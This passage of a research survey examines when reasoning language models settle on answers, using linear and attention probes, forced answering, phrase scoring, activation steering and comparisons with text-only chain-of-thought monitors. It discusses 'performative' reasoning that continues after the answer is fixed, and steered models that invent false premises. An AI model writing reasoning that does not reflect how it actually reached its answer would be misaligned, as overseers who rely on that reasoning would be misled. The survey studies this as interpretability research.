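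*Why2Speak* (2026) studies a model that can act or abstain. It probes the decision a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the reasoning, and at the end, and compares the probes with a classifier that sees only the text. The text classifier had an AUC of 0.631. The probes at the first three points scored between 0.64 and 0.68, which is not a statistically significant improvement, while the probe at the end scored 0.976. By contrast, *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) finds that the first token of the chain of thought already indicates fairly reliably whether a reasoning model will refuse or comply with a request.

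### Arithmetic worked out along the way

In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) looked for answers to small arithmetic problems inside models before the models wrote any reasoning, and mostly did not find them. A typical problem is "A=1+B, B=2+3; A=?". The prompt contains three worked examples in the same format, and the model then writes a fixed sequence of steps: A=1+B, B=2+3, B=5, A=1+B, A=1+5, A=6. All values are single digits, and the models solved nearly all the problems.

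The problems come in five levels, which differ in the number of operations, the order of the equations and whether there is an equation that the model doesn't need. For every token position, every layer and every variable, Kudo and colleagues trained a separate linear probe to predict the variable's value:

predicted digit = the largest entry of Wx + b.

W has one row for each digit, so the probe gives each digit a score and picks the highest. Each probe learned from 10,000 problems and faced 2,000 new ones that shared no arithmetic expression with the training set. This prevented it from memorising that 2+3 goes with 5. The researchers then recorded when each value first became decodable, which they defined as

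t* = the first position t at which the best layer's accuracy exceeds 90%.

The chain of thought begins at position 0, so a negative t* would mean that the value was available before any reasoning was written. The table gives the highest accuracy that any probe reached before position 0 in Qwen2.5-7B.

| Level | Example | Operations | Final answer | Other values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A=1+B, B=2; A=? | 1 | 35.8% | B: 100% |
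| 2 | A=2+3, B=1+A; B=? | 2 | 21.6% | A: 49.2% |
| 3 | A=1+B, B=2+3; A=? | 2 | 17.9% | B: 50.5% |
| 4 | A=1+B, B=2+3, C=4+5; A=? | 2 | 17.2% | B: 47.7%, C: 43.7% |
| 5 | A=1+B, B=2+C, C=1+2; A=? | 3 | 18.1% | B: 22.6%, C: 50.6% |

The only value above the 90% threshold was B at level 1, which is given directly in the problem. While the model wrote its reasoning, the probes reached at least 94% for every value it needed. In the level 3 example, B first passed the threshold in the step "B=5", and A in the final step, "A=6".

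Kudo and colleagues tested nine models with 3 to 34 billion parameters on level 3 and found the same order in all of them. The probes' accuracy on the final answer before reasoning was between 17.8% and 26.0%. For five models it was exactly 17.8%, which suggests that their probes had learned only to predict the most common digit.

Probes recovered the one-step sums, however, about half the time before the reasoning began, and recovered B at level 3 in Qwen2.5-32B 67.4% of the time. The models therefore seem to contain some information about these intermediate values at that stage. This counts as a negative result under a 90% threshold, although a similar amount of partial information might look like a modest success on a yes/no task.

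The most surprising result is at level 1, where the probes recovered the sum only 35.8% of the time, although a model with 7 billion parameters can very probably add 1 and 2 without writing anything down. The model probably does not do the sum while reading the problem because the worked examples show that it will do so in writing. The result for the value C at level 4 also fits this explanation. Once the reasoning began, the probes never recovered C more than 24% of the time, as if the model had dropped a calculation that the answer did not require. However, the probes are linear, so they could miss a value that the model stores in a more complicated form.

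Kudo and colleagues conclude that the models compute their answers while writing the reasoning, and their interventions on the activations support this. They see no real conflict with the results on yes/no questions. They argue that sports and similar questions can be answered from general knowledge, and that the probes performed poorly on Logical Deduction, the task most like the one they studied.

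Several other tests on multi-step problems gave similar results. On the synthetic puzzles of Han and colleagues, Qwen3.5-4B gave the right answer 98.7% of the time after reasoning, but their probe recovered that answer at the end of the prompt only 17.8% of the time, against a chance rate of 18.0%. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) reports that probes for the final answer also stayed close to chance before the reasoning on school mathematics word problems. The model tested there solved 95.0% of the standard problems with written reasoning and only 24.1% without it, so there was usually no correct answer to find at that stage.

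### Forecasting success instead of the answer

Some studies predict, before or near the start of the reasoning, whether the model's answer will be right. This is different from predicting what the answer will be, though the two are easy to confuse. Suppose a model answers yes to two questions but is right about only one. A probe for the answer "yes" should give both questions a high score, while a probe for correctness should give a high score only to the one it got right.

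David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, trained a probe on 1,500 competition mathematics problems, half easy and half hard. The study used Qwen3-8B, which is a reasoning model, and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct. The probe combined the last layer's vectors at the first four tokens of the chain of thought and predicted whether the final answer would be correct. Its AUC averaged 0.84. A forecast based on next-token uncertainty and text length never exceeded 0.59.

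David interprets this as evidence about how early a model commits to an outcome. However, the probe could do well just by detecting how hard a problem is. Qwen3-8B solved 85.1% of the easy problems and 32.1% of the hard ones. Given those rates, a predictor that rated every easy problem as more likely to be solved than every hard one, using no other information, would achieve an AUC of about 0.77.

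The probe detected something beyond this split, since its AUC was 0.77 among the easy problems alone and 0.72 among the hard ones. But difficulty also varies within each group. Responses were also limited to 512 tokens, which is short for a reasoning model, so the probe may partly have been predicting whether the model would finish within the limit.

Even a perfect correctness probe would not show that the model had an answer. A person can look at a long multiplication and know that they will get it right before they know the result. Similarly, the models solved nearly all of the arithmetic problems that Kudo and colleagues used, so anyone could have predicted success before the reasoning began, even though the answers were not yet decodable.

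Correctness probes are still useful for estimating how reliable a model will be. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (*No Answer Needed*, 2025) trained them on the model's internal state after it read a trivia question but before it wrote anything. The probes also worked on other sets of knowledge questions, and their scores were closely related to whether a model would reply "I don't know". This suggests they measure something like confidence.

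Simple features of the question can contribute too. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) found that prompt length alone predicted better than chance whether a model's code would pass its tests. The researchers therefore removed the linear effect of length from the activations before training the probe, a precaution that would also make sense for answer probes.

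### Recall, computation and the number of possible answers

The tasks with the best early forecasts differ from the arithmetic problems in two ways. They depend mostly on recall or on recognising a category, such as noticing that an iPhone is in the wrong century, while the arithmetic takes several dependent steps. They also have only two possible answers, whereas a variable in the arithmetic problems can be any of ten digits.

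An early signal can be easier to detect when there are fewer possible answers. A probe can predict a yes/no verdict from a general concept such as "implausible", but to recover a digit, it has to distinguish ten values. If it could only narrow the digit down to two options, it would be right half the time.

But having two possible answers is not enough to make the answer available early. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, tested this across 12 tasks, all with a fixed set of possible answers. They trained a small network to transform a vector from the chain of thought so that the model's output matrix would map it to the final answer. In one task, Parity, the model must decide whether a certain digit appears an even or odd number of times in a sequence. In another, Cycle, the model is given a list of one-way links that form either one large ring or two smaller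 ones, and must decide whether a path connects two of the points.

Both tasks have two possible answers, and at the start of the reasoning, the probes' accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing. On Parity, accuracy stayed near 50% while the model counted and exceeded 90% only after it had counted the last digit. This happened even in a version of Qwen2.5-7B that Xu and colleagues had trained on these tasks with reinforcement learning. Without written reasoning, the models could do little better than guess. On simpler tasks, the early states contained a rough signal of the answer, which the researchers attribute to pattern matching rather than to a plan for the reasoning.

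The need for several dependent steps therefore explains more of the difference than the number of possible answers does. Logical Deduction fits this account because it has two possible answers, requires some computation, and produced middling probe scores. Boppana and colleagues' finding that DeepSeek-R1's answers to MMLU questions were decodable from the start of the chain of thought also fits, since those questions have four options and mostly require recall. The account does not explain every case, such as the late decision in *Why2Speak*.

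None of the studies above tested recall questions with many possible answers, such as the birthplaces of famous people, where the model writes some reasoning before answering. If probes could recover those answers at the end of the prompt, the small number of answer options in those studies could no longer plausibly explain the probes' successes.

Whether a problem needs several written steps also depends on the model. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that most of the models it tested solved more than 90% of three-digit multiplications without written reasoning, but even frontier models could not solve five-digit ones. A larger model may therefore be able to compute an answer before writing anything when a smaller one needs written steps. But a model that can compute an answer early may not do so. In the level 3 arithmetic problems, Qwen2.5-32B had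 more information about the intermediate value before reasoning than the 7-billion-parameter version did, but its final answer was no easier to decode.

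## Measuring when the answer settles during the reasoning

If a model has no answer when it starts writing, it has to reach one somewhere in its chain of thought. To find where, researchers take a finished chain of thought and estimate, at many points along it, which answer the model favours. They use three main methods, and the results depend a good deal on which one they choose.

### Forced answering

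Forced answering means cutting off the chain of thought and making the model answer immediately. It needs only the question, the model's own reasoning and a cue to answer.

1. Cut the reasoning after some sentence or paragraph.
2. Add the marker that ends the reasoning, then a cue such as "Therefore, the final answer is".
3. Record the model's answer and the probability it assigns to it.
4. Repeat with a longer piece of the reasoning.

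For multiple-choice questions, Boppana and colleagues compare only the scores of the letters A to D and turn those four into probabilities. Scalena and colleagues let the model write out an answer and use software to check whether it is equivalent to its final answer, so 3/2 counts as equal to 1.5.

Without the cue, the test can become circular. Under greedy decoding, a model always writes its most probable next token, so if researchers cut its reasoning at any point and let it continue, it will write the same text and reach the same answer. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, point out that such re-runs cannot show whether the model committed early. The answers would match even if the model had no preference until its last sentence.

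The model runs all its layers on every token of the cue, so it may work out the answer there rather than before it. A correct forced answer therefore shows only that the model can reach the answer from that point. The interruption is also unnatural, and a model stopped in the middle of a sum may output the number it was just working on. Scalena and colleagues acknowledge that the cue also pushes the model to choose when it might otherwise have kept deliberating.

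### Attention probes

A probe doesn't change what the model writes. Boppana and colleagues first tried ordinary linear probes, which predict the final answer from the vector at a single token. These probes did little better than chance at every layer and position in the chain of thought.

Probing is harder in the middle of a chain of thought than at the colon of the sports prompt, where the probes always read the same position. The latest token might be a comma or part of a digression, and its vector may not contain the answer even if an earlier token's vector does.

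An attention probe gets around this by combining the vectors of many tokens. It learns which tokens to weight heavily. In its simplest form, it gives token j the weight

αⱼ = exp(q · hⱼ) / Σ exp(q · hₖ),

where hⱼ is the token's vector at some layer, q is a learned direction, and the sum runs over all the tokens so far. It then predicts the answer from the weighted average:

P(answer) = softmax(U · Σ αⱼhⱼ),

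where U is a learned matrix with one row for each possible answer. If three tokens have values of 0, 3 and 0 for q · h, their weights are about 5%, 91% and 5%, and the prediction depends almost entirely on the second token.

Boppana and colleagues trained one such probe for each layer. They labelled every chain of thought with the model's final answer, and trained on openings of random length so that the probe would work at any point. The probe can then be applied to longer and longer openings of a new chain of thought, giving an updated prediction of the final answer each time.

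A probe with access to the whole text may only be detecting an answer the model has already written, such as "so it must be B". It could also keep giving weight to an old token after the model has moved on to another candidate.

A failed probe is just as hard to interpret. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* used linear probes to look for the digits of a sum at the end of the prompt. The probes were about 23% accurate, slightly worse than always guessing the most common digit. Yet in a related test on mostly shorter sums, the same models were right 98 to 99% of the time when they had to answer immediately after the prompt.

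### Scoring answer phrases

The instrument that Zhang and colleagues propose uses neither a trained probe nor the model's choice of answer. It asks how probable the model considers certain phrases as the next stretch of text. For a phrase y made of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the score is

S(y) = Σ log p(yₜ | the text so far, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).

Researchers list in advance the phrases that count as each answer, such as "Verdict: yes" and "Verdict: no". If an answer has several phrases, they add up the phrases' probabilities before taking the logarithm. For a yes/no question, the difference between the scores is the log-odds,

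δ = S(yes) − S(no),

and the model's probability of "yes", considering only these two answers, is 1/(1 + e^(−δ)). A δ of 0 means an even split, and a δ of 2 means 88% for "yes".

If each answer has just one phrase, δ equals the result of forced answering with "Verdict:" as the cue. Both scores include the log-probability of "Verdict:", which cancels in the subtraction and leaves the difference between the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no" after it. δ avoids the circularity of greedy re-runs, but it still measures what the model would output on a line that it might not yet produce on its own.

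The result also depends on which phrases are scored. When Zhang and colleagues scored only the answer words instead of whole answer lines, the preferred answer stayed the same at 89% to 100% of positions, depending on the task. They therefore describe δ as a preference among specified phrases rather than a belief.

### Answers the text has not yet given

Boppana and colleagues compared attention probes and forced answering with a third method that used only the text. They gave the reasoning so far to another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and asked whether the reasoning had reached an answer. This text monitor could name one of the four options or reply "N/A" if the reasoning did not yet indicate one.

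The reasoning came from DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS 120B. The questions came from a corrected version of MMLU and from GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics. On MMLU, the probes and the forced answers were accurate from the start of the reasoning, while the monitor reached similar accuracy only later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started close to chance and improved roughly together.

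Boppana and colleagues call reasoning "performative" if the model is already confident of its answer but keeps writing as though it were not. To measure this, they calculated how fast the probe's and the monitor's accuracy rose at each 5% step of the reasoning, then averaged the differences between the two rates. If the probe's accuracy stays at 90% throughout while the monitor's climbs steadily from 50% to 90%, the performativity rate is 0.4.

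| Performativity rate | Probe against monitor | Forced answer against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The rate compares slopes, so it can miss a large constant gap. If the probe rose from 50% to 90% while the monitor rose from 10% to 50%, the rate would be zero, even though the monitor would stay 40 points below the probe. A low rate alone therefore doesn't show that the text keeps pace with the model. On GPQA-Diamond, however, the forecasts started close together, so there was no such constant gap.

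A high rate also needs careful interpretation. The monitor has an "N/A" option so that it won't answer from its own knowledge. When the model can answer a question from memory, the monitor will therefore trail the probe until the model writes its answer down. This gap shows that the model could have answered sooner, but not whether the text in between is a pretence.

On a question about the meaning of the term "New World Order", the probe predicted option B with more than 90% confidence before DeepSeek-R1 had written anything. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's forecast did not change. On a question about the output of a print statement in Python 3, the probe at first leaned towards the answer that would be right in Python 2, and its confidence in that answer grew. At the 38th step, the model wrote about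 how the two versions differ, and both its text and the probe's forecast switched to another answer.

On MMLU, 215 of 522 chains were like the first, in that the probe's confidence in the final answer stayed at 90% or more from start to finish. Backtracking and similar changes of course were less than half as frequent in these chains as in the rest.

Model size also seems to affect when the answer settles. Boppana and colleagues repeated the MMLU test on four smaller models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, that had been trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's outputs. At the start of the reasoning, the probe predicted the answers of larger models better. With the smallest model, it began near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the reasoning. But the 7-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter models gave much the same results, so the trend depends largely on the smallest model and DeepSeek-R1,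 which also differs from the others in architecture and training. A plausible explanation for the trend is that small models know fewer of the answers and have to work out more of them.

If the answer is available early, the model could stop reasoning early. Boppana and colleagues ended the reasoning once the probe reached a chosen confidence and used the probe's prediction as the answer. They report using up to 80% fewer tokens on MMLU and 30% fewer on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy. At the thresholds they discuss in detail, DeepSeek-R1 retained 97% of its accuracy on both benchmarks while using 68% fewer tokens on MMLU and 50% fewer on GPQA-Diamond.

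The second of those savings is surprising because DeepSeek-R1's performativity rate on GPQA-Diamond was almost zero, yet half of its reasoning could be cut with little loss of accuracy. The answer became identifiable from the text at about the same pace as from the probe, and the model kept writing afterward.

### One large jump

Scalena and colleagues study that remaining stretch by applying forced answering after every sentence in the reasoning of gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 4 26B. The problems came from two sets of competition mathematics (MATH-500 and AIME 2025), a set of logic puzzles (ZebraLogic) and GPQA-Diamond.

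At each cut they record the step confidence pᵢ, the highest probability that the model gives to any first token of an answer after reading i sentences. They compare it with a threshold halfway between the confidence without any reasoning and the confidence after all n sentences:

τ = p₀ + ½(pₙ − p₀).

Each cut then belongs to one of three stages. It is a no-guess if the confidence is at or below τ, a mid-guess if it is above τ but the forced answer differs from the final one, and a final-guess if it is above τ and the answers match. The commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest rise, pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁.

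Take an invented chain of six sentences that ends on the answer 15. The threshold is 0.20 + ½(0.98 − 0.20) = 0.59.

| Sentences read | Forced answer | Confidence | Change | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 0.20 | | no-guess |
| 1 | 27 | 0.25 | +0.05 | no-guess |
| 2 | 27 | 0.70 | +0.45 | mid-guess |
| 3 | 27 | 0.30 | −0.40 | no-guess |
| 4 | 15 | 0.90 | +0.60 | final-guess |
| 5 | 15 | 0.95 | +0.05 | final-guess |
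| 6 | 15 | 0.98 | +0.03 | final-guess |

The boundary is the fourth sentence. But if the confidence after two sentences had been 0.90, the largest rise would have come there, while the model still preferred 27. An appendix to the paper defines step confidence as the probability of the first token of the eventual answer, which avoids this problem. Under that definition, a mid-guess could hardly ever have high confidence, so the three stages seem to need the original definition and the boundary the appendix's.

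Another problem with looking at first tokens is that different answers can share one. If the model reads numbers digit by digit, 49 and 420 both begin with the token "4", so confidence in one looks like confidence in the other. Scalena and colleagues discard chains where this happens. Such collisions are rare on most of the datasets, but the collision rate for Gemma 4 on AIME was 57%.

In gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on MATH-500, the confidence values formed two clusters, one near the level without reasoning and one near the final level. The largest jump in a chain was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Scalena and colleagues conclude that the answer usually emerges abruptly, in a single sentence.

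Part of this pattern follows from which chains they kept. They dropped every chain where the model could answer correctly without reasoning, and every chain where the reasoning raised its confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5. In the remaining chains, confidence had to start low and end high. Every chain also has a largest jump, even if confidence climbs gradually, so the existence of a boundary doesn't show that the change was abrupt. The ratio of the largest jump to the second largest is more informative. It would be 1 if confidence rose in equal steps, so a ratio of 4.6 does suggest an abrupt change.

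An abrupt jump could still occur just because the model has written down its answer. A model that works through a calculation and writes "so x = 49" will give 49 as its forced answer from then on, because it can copy the number. The definition doesn't distinguish this kind of boundary from one where the model favours an answer it hasn't yet written. A boundary halfway through the reasoning may therefore mean only that the model wrote down its result and spent the other half checking it. Boppana and colleagues' comparison with a text monitor is meant to separate these two cases.

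Gemma 4 typically reached the boundary after 13 to 23% of its reasoning, depending on the problem set, and gpt-oss-20b after 43 to 68%. Confidence stayed above the threshold afterwards, but the models kept writing as if they had not settled on an answer. Sentences starting with words like "wait" and "but" were about as frequent after the boundary as before it.

Many chains contained mid-guesses before the boundary. On MATH-500, gpt-oss-20b's chains with mid-guesses averaged 688 tokens, and those without averaged 306. When the model reasoned about the same problem several times, its mid-guesses overlapped heavily, so they are unlikely to be random noise caused by the interruption. Some may still be intermediate results rather than candidate answers.

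Scalena and colleagues call the text after the boundary "epiphenomenal", meaning that it accompanies the process without affecting the outcome. Forced answering at the boundary supports only the weaker claim that the model doesn't need the later text to reach its answer. To test whether that text can still affect the answer, they added or subtracted up to 5 from numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on AIME problems, then forced an answer.

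| Share of numbers altered | Answer survives when the altered numbers come before the boundary | Answer survives when they come after it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

When half of the later numbers were altered, the answer changed in 28% of runs, so the later text has some effect. A wrong number near the end can override a result the model had reached much earlier. This doesn't show that the unaltered text helped produce the answer, since it might have left the answer unchanged.

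The two columns are also not fully comparable. When the researchers altered later numbers, the model could still see its intact reasoning up to the boundary. When they altered earlier numbers, they removed everything after the boundary, so the model had no unaltered copy of its result. The difference between the columns probably exaggerates how much more the earlier text matters. A fairer test would alter the earlier numbers and leave the later text in place.

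Scalena and colleagues also tried to detect commitment as it happens. They trained attention probes to classify a chain, from its most recent sentences, as being at a no-guess, a mid-guess or a final-guess. With gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500, stopping at the first sentence that the probe classed as a final-guess cut the reasoning by 39% and kept 89% of the accuracy. Waiting for five such sentences in a row cut the reasoning by 26% and kept 98% of the accuracy. The probes also worked on the other problem sets without retraining, though on ZebraLogic accuracy fell from 97% to 86%. The probes may partly be detecting how a model writes once it has a result.

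### How early is an early verdict?

Zhang and colleagues wanted a cleaner setting with an unmistakable moment of answering. They gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct four numbers and asked whether their sum was even. The model had to fill in five lines: the sum of the first pair, the sum of the second pair, the total, "even" or "odd", and "yes" or "no".

They define three quantities. The answer onset is the first token at which a simple program can extract the verdict from the text. The commitment time is the first token before the onset at which δ favours the eventual answer, has a size of at least 2, and never again changes sign before the onset. The lead is the difference:

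lead = answer onset − commitment time.

The invented run below uses the numbers 3, 4, 2 and 5. Zhang and colleagues calculate δ at every token, but this example gives it only at the end of each line, which is enough to show the idea.

| Token | Line just completed | δ | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | s1 = 3 + 4 = 7 | +2.2 | 90% |
| 24 | s2 = 2 + 5 = 7 | −0.8 | 31% |
| 35 | total = 7 + 7 = 14 | +1.1 | 75% |
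| 38 | parity = even | +2.6 | 93% |
| 43 | Verdict: yes | | |

The preference at token 12 is strong and correct, but it doesn't count because its sign changes later. At token 35, the preference has the correct sign but is too weak. The commitment time is token 38, so the lead is 43 − 38 = 5 tokens.

In this example, the model commits before it writes "yes" but after it writes "even", which amounts to the same answer. The real results need checking for cases like this. The table gives the average leads for the four versions of the task and for a rerun with stricter formatting. The median for the last task covers only the runs the model got right.

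| Task | Mean onset | Mean lead | Median lead | Mean lead in the rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the sum even? | 43.1 | 17.4 | 10 | 3.5 |
| The same, reworded | 53.8 | 19.7 | 10 | 4.7 |
| The same, with "affirmative" and "negative" | 41.3 | 17.2 | 9 | 4.2 |
| Is one sum larger than another? | 36.6 | 31.1 | 36 | 13.7 |

In the original format, "yes" comes roughly five tokens after "even" and nine or ten tokens after the last digit of the total, depending on how the model splits words. By these counts, the median lead of 10 tokens starts when the model finishes writing the total, with almost nothing left to work out. In the rerun, the leads are short enough to start only after the model has written "even" or "odd". So in the questions about even sums, the model's preference typically settles once the deciding arithmetic has been written.

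The mean leads are longer than the medians because in some runs the preference settled much earlier. Some of those early preferences may have matched the eventual answer by luck. Zhang and colleagues also tested a rule that treats the model as committed as soon as |δ| is at least 2 and δ has kept the same sign for three tokens. In the basic task, the model met this rule almost as soon as it began to write, and its preference at that point matched the eventual answer only 52% of the time. The model thus often starts with a strong preference unrelated to the sum. When such a preference happens to match the eventual answer and never flips, it counts as a very early commitment under the definition.

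When the task was to compare two sums, by contrast, the preference settled within the first few tokens in most runs, before the model had written either sum, and the simple rule predicted the answer 95% of the time. A model may be able to estimate which pair of numbers has the larger sum without adding them up, whereas whether a sum is even depends on exact digits. But a constant preference for one verdict would produce the same result if most answers happened to go that way. In the rerun, the lead on this task shrank to 13.7 tokens, so the model had probably written both sums before the preference settled.

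The model answered 10 of the 64 comparisons wrongly. In eight of those, its preference settled on the wrong answer before the verdict, by 18.6 tokens on average. This confirms that δ tracks the model's upcoming answer, not the correct one. Steering δ had little effect, so it is doubtful that δ also controls the answer.

### An answer that comes and goes

In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, the early answers that later disappear come from three successive versions of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, an openly documented model. The first version came from supervised fine-tuning (training on example responses), the second from training on preferences between responses, and the third from reinforcement learning.

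On 100 addition problems with two or four digits, the first and last versions answered 99% and 98% correctly when they had to respond right after the prompt. Their accuracy fell to between 17% and 22% when they were first given two-thirds of a written solution, but was between 89% and 96% when they were given the whole solution up to the final answer.

In a larger test with four- and six-digit sums, the study forced the models to answer after every step of their reasoning. A run counted as committed from the first step after which every forced answer was correct. In every combination of model and problem length, at most 19% of runs had committed by halfway through the reasoning, and at most 44% by 80% of the way through.

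This definition is stricter than the others because it requires the correct answer, so a model that settled on a wrong sum early would never count as committed. But this requirement can't explain the collapse in the middle, which also occurred in solutions that reached the correct answer.

The most likely explanation is the interruption. A model stopped halfway through a column addition may give the digits it has just written instead of the whole sum. The study makes this point and warns against concluding that the model no longer knows the answer. Multiple-choice questions hide the problem. When Boppana and colleagues force an answer, they compare only the letters A to D, so a partial result can't appear.

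Even so, written reasoning can override an answer that the model could have given immediately. The study found 10 problems that both versions answered correctly without reasoning, but that the earlier version got wrong in its written solution. After both versions read these faulty solutions, the earlier version repeated the wrong answer in all 10 cases and the later version did so in seven.

These sums also show that the choice of problems affects the results. Scalena and colleagues would have excluded nearly all of the 100 problems because the model can answer them without reasoning. On MMLU, such questions produced the clearest cases of early settling, but also cases where the answer was present at the start and became stable only near the end.

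### Task difficulty or model family

Boppana and colleagues conclude that task difficulty determines how much of the reasoning is performative. Scalena and colleagues reply that the model family has a stronger effect. Their evidence is that Gemma 4's boundaries came early on all four problem sets and gpt-oss-20b's came late on all four, with no overlap between the ranges.

The two claims cover different ranges of difficulty. DeepSeek-R1's rate fell from 0.417 on a set that mostly tests recall to 0.012 on one that requires long reasoning. Scalena and colleagues have no recall set, and their filter removes questions that a model can answer without reasoning. Without these easier questions, they were likely to find that difficulty matters less.

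They also measure the boundary as a share of the total length, so it depends on how much the model writes after reaching its answer. Suppose two models each need 1,000 tokens to reach an answer. If one then checks its work for 1,000 tokens and the other for 4,000, their boundaries fall at 50% and 20%. So Gemma 4 may reach its answers no sooner than gpt-oss-20b and just spend longer checking them.

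Boppana and colleagues' figures show that the rate also depends on the model. On GPQA-Diamond, it was 0.012 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.227 for GPT-OSS 120B, and GPT-OSS's rate on the hard questions was more than half its rate on the easy ones. Results from the smaller models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 suggest that how hard a question is depends partly on the model.

The simplest explanation for both sets of results is that a question's difficulty, relative to what the model can do unaided, determines how much reasoning the model needs to reach an answer, while its training determines how long it continues after that. Researchers could test this by measuring when the answer settles, in tokens as well as percentages, using the same models and keeping the easy questions in.

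## Whether the decoded state causes the answer

An answer that settles early may not influence the model's final written answer. A barometer predicts storms, but moving its needle by hand doesn't change the weather, because air pressure affects the needle and the storm separately. The state at the colon of the Mbappé prompt could likewise predict the verdict without causing it, if the model computes the verdict afresh from the sentences it writes.

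Researchers test whether the decoded state causes the answer by changing the state and checking whether the answer changes. A push towards "no" has to produce more "no" answers, not just more mistakes. It also has to have a larger effect than an equally large push in an unrelated direction, because any large enough disturbance will change some answers. The model must still be able to do the task, since a model that can no longer reason will also change its answers.

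### Steering towards yes or no

Cox and colleagues steered their five models with the same directions that their probes used:

x̃ₜ = xₜ + αw.

Here xₜ is the residual stream at token t in the layer where the probe had its highest AUC, w is the probe's direction, and α sets the strength. A positive α pushes towards yes and a negative α towards no. For questions that a model had correctly answered yes, the researchers tried α = −2, −4 and so on down to −20. For questions it had correctly answered no, they tried 2 to 20.

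The control experiment used a random direction r for each question, at right angles to w and of the same length (r · w = 0 and ‖r‖ = ‖w‖). Steering along these random directions also flipped many answers, and the flip rate generally levelled off around 50%. Random guessing would give the same rate, so a 50% flip rate may only mean that steering has ruined the model's reasoning.

Cox and colleagues present the flip rates as curves over α and give no single figure for each model. The probe direction flipped more answers than the random directions for every model and task. The gap was widest in the two largest models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, because the random directions flipped fewer answers in them. The probe direction worked about equally well in all five models. In the smaller models, general disruption could account for more of the flips.

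The rates also exclude responses with no readable answer, which became more common as α grew and ended most of the sweeps early. If steering garbles 60 of 100 responses and reverses 30 of the other 40, the flip rate is 75%, although only 30 of the 100 answers were reversed. The random directions were tested partly on questions the model had got wrong. Those answers may be easier to flip, which probably makes the gap between the two conditions look smaller.

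Steering had little effect on any of the four tasks in GPT-OSS 20B, the one reasoning model Cox and colleagues tested. They speculate that reinforcement learning makes such models rely more on the text they write. However, Esakkiraja and colleagues left this model out of their own steering tests because they thought its mixture-of-experts architecture, which sends each token through only some of the model's components, called for a different steering technique. They did flip many decisions in two other reasoning models, so reasoning training alone does not prevent steering from working.

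### Invented premises and conclusions that do not follow

When steering produced a wrong answer, Cox and colleagues used another language model, GPT-5-mini, to check whether the written reasoning contained a false premise and whether the conclusion followed from the premises. The table gives the results for a random sample of 200 flipped answers.

| | Conclusion follows | Conclusion does not follow |
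|---|---|---|
| All premises true | 5 ("sound") | 40 ("non-entailment") |
| At least one premise false | 47 ("confabulation") | 108 ("hallucination") |

In one confabulation, a model steered towards yes with α = 8 wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, which supported the wrong answer. In one case of non-entailment, the prompt included the statement that limes are the cheapest fruit on a stand, and Gemma 2 2B then had to judge that statement. When steered towards no, it repeated that limes are the cheapest but concluded that the statement was implausible.

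Cox and colleagues use both patterns to defend the view that the decoded state causes the answer. Confabulation suggests that the model can still reason, since it has to choose falsehoods that support the steered answer. Non-entailment suggests that steering can change the answer without acting through the written reasoning, since that reasoning still supports the other answer.

The sample gives these arguments limited support. More than half of the flips had both a false premise and a conclusion that did not follow, which looks more like damaged reasoning. This share rose with steering strength. The judge was also inconsistent at the boundaries between categories. When it classified the same 200 responses again, it relabeled 11 of the 40 non-entailment cases and 13 of the 47 confabulations as hallucinations.

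Reasoning that leads to a wrong answer must contain a false premise or a faulty inference. Cox and colleagues classified only wrong answers, so they were bound to find some mixture of these patterns. The proportions would be more informative if compared with those for mistakes the same models make without steering.

### Where the steering acts

Cox and colleagues point out a more basic limit. They added w at every token after the prompt, including those of the final answer, so steering may have changed the answer directly as the model wrote it. This would explain non-entailment without any early commitment, because the model could write true premises and then be steered to an answer that doesn't follow from them.

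A simple preference for one letter cannot explain the result, because the researchers shuffled which letter meant yes. The push would have to affect which option the model selects, whatever its letter. Such a push still cannot explain confabulation, where the false premise comes before the answer. Steering must have changed the reasoning in those cases, but the changed reasoning may then have produced the answer, as an ordinary mistake would.

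The steering also begins only after the colon, so it never alters the state that the probe used. The experiment shows that a direction found at the colon can change answers when it is added later, but not that the model's own state at the colon affected its answers. Cox and colleagues therefore claim to have found a causal, "answer-relevant direction" and take no position on whether they edited a commitment.

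They also decoded the directions with the output matrix to see what they represent. In Gemma 2 2B, the direction for social questions gave "benefit" on the yes side and "warning" and "nightmare" on the no side, along with several meaningless fragments. This fits their view that the probes detect general concepts. Steering a model towards "nightmare" could easily change both what it writes about an action and its verdict on that action.

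### Removing or replacing the reasoning

Researchers can also change the text instead of the activations. In *Measuring faithfulness in chain of thought reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) truncated models' reasoning or added mistakes to it, and found that the models' reliance on the reasoning varied greatly between tasks. The ellipsis and the edited reasoning that Cox and colleagues used on the sports questions are versions of these tests. Cox and colleagues ran both on all four tasks, with 50 correct answers for each model and task. GPT-5 made small edits, such as a negation or a swapped word, that did not state the new answer.

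The table gives the lowest and highest share of answers that changed among the five models.
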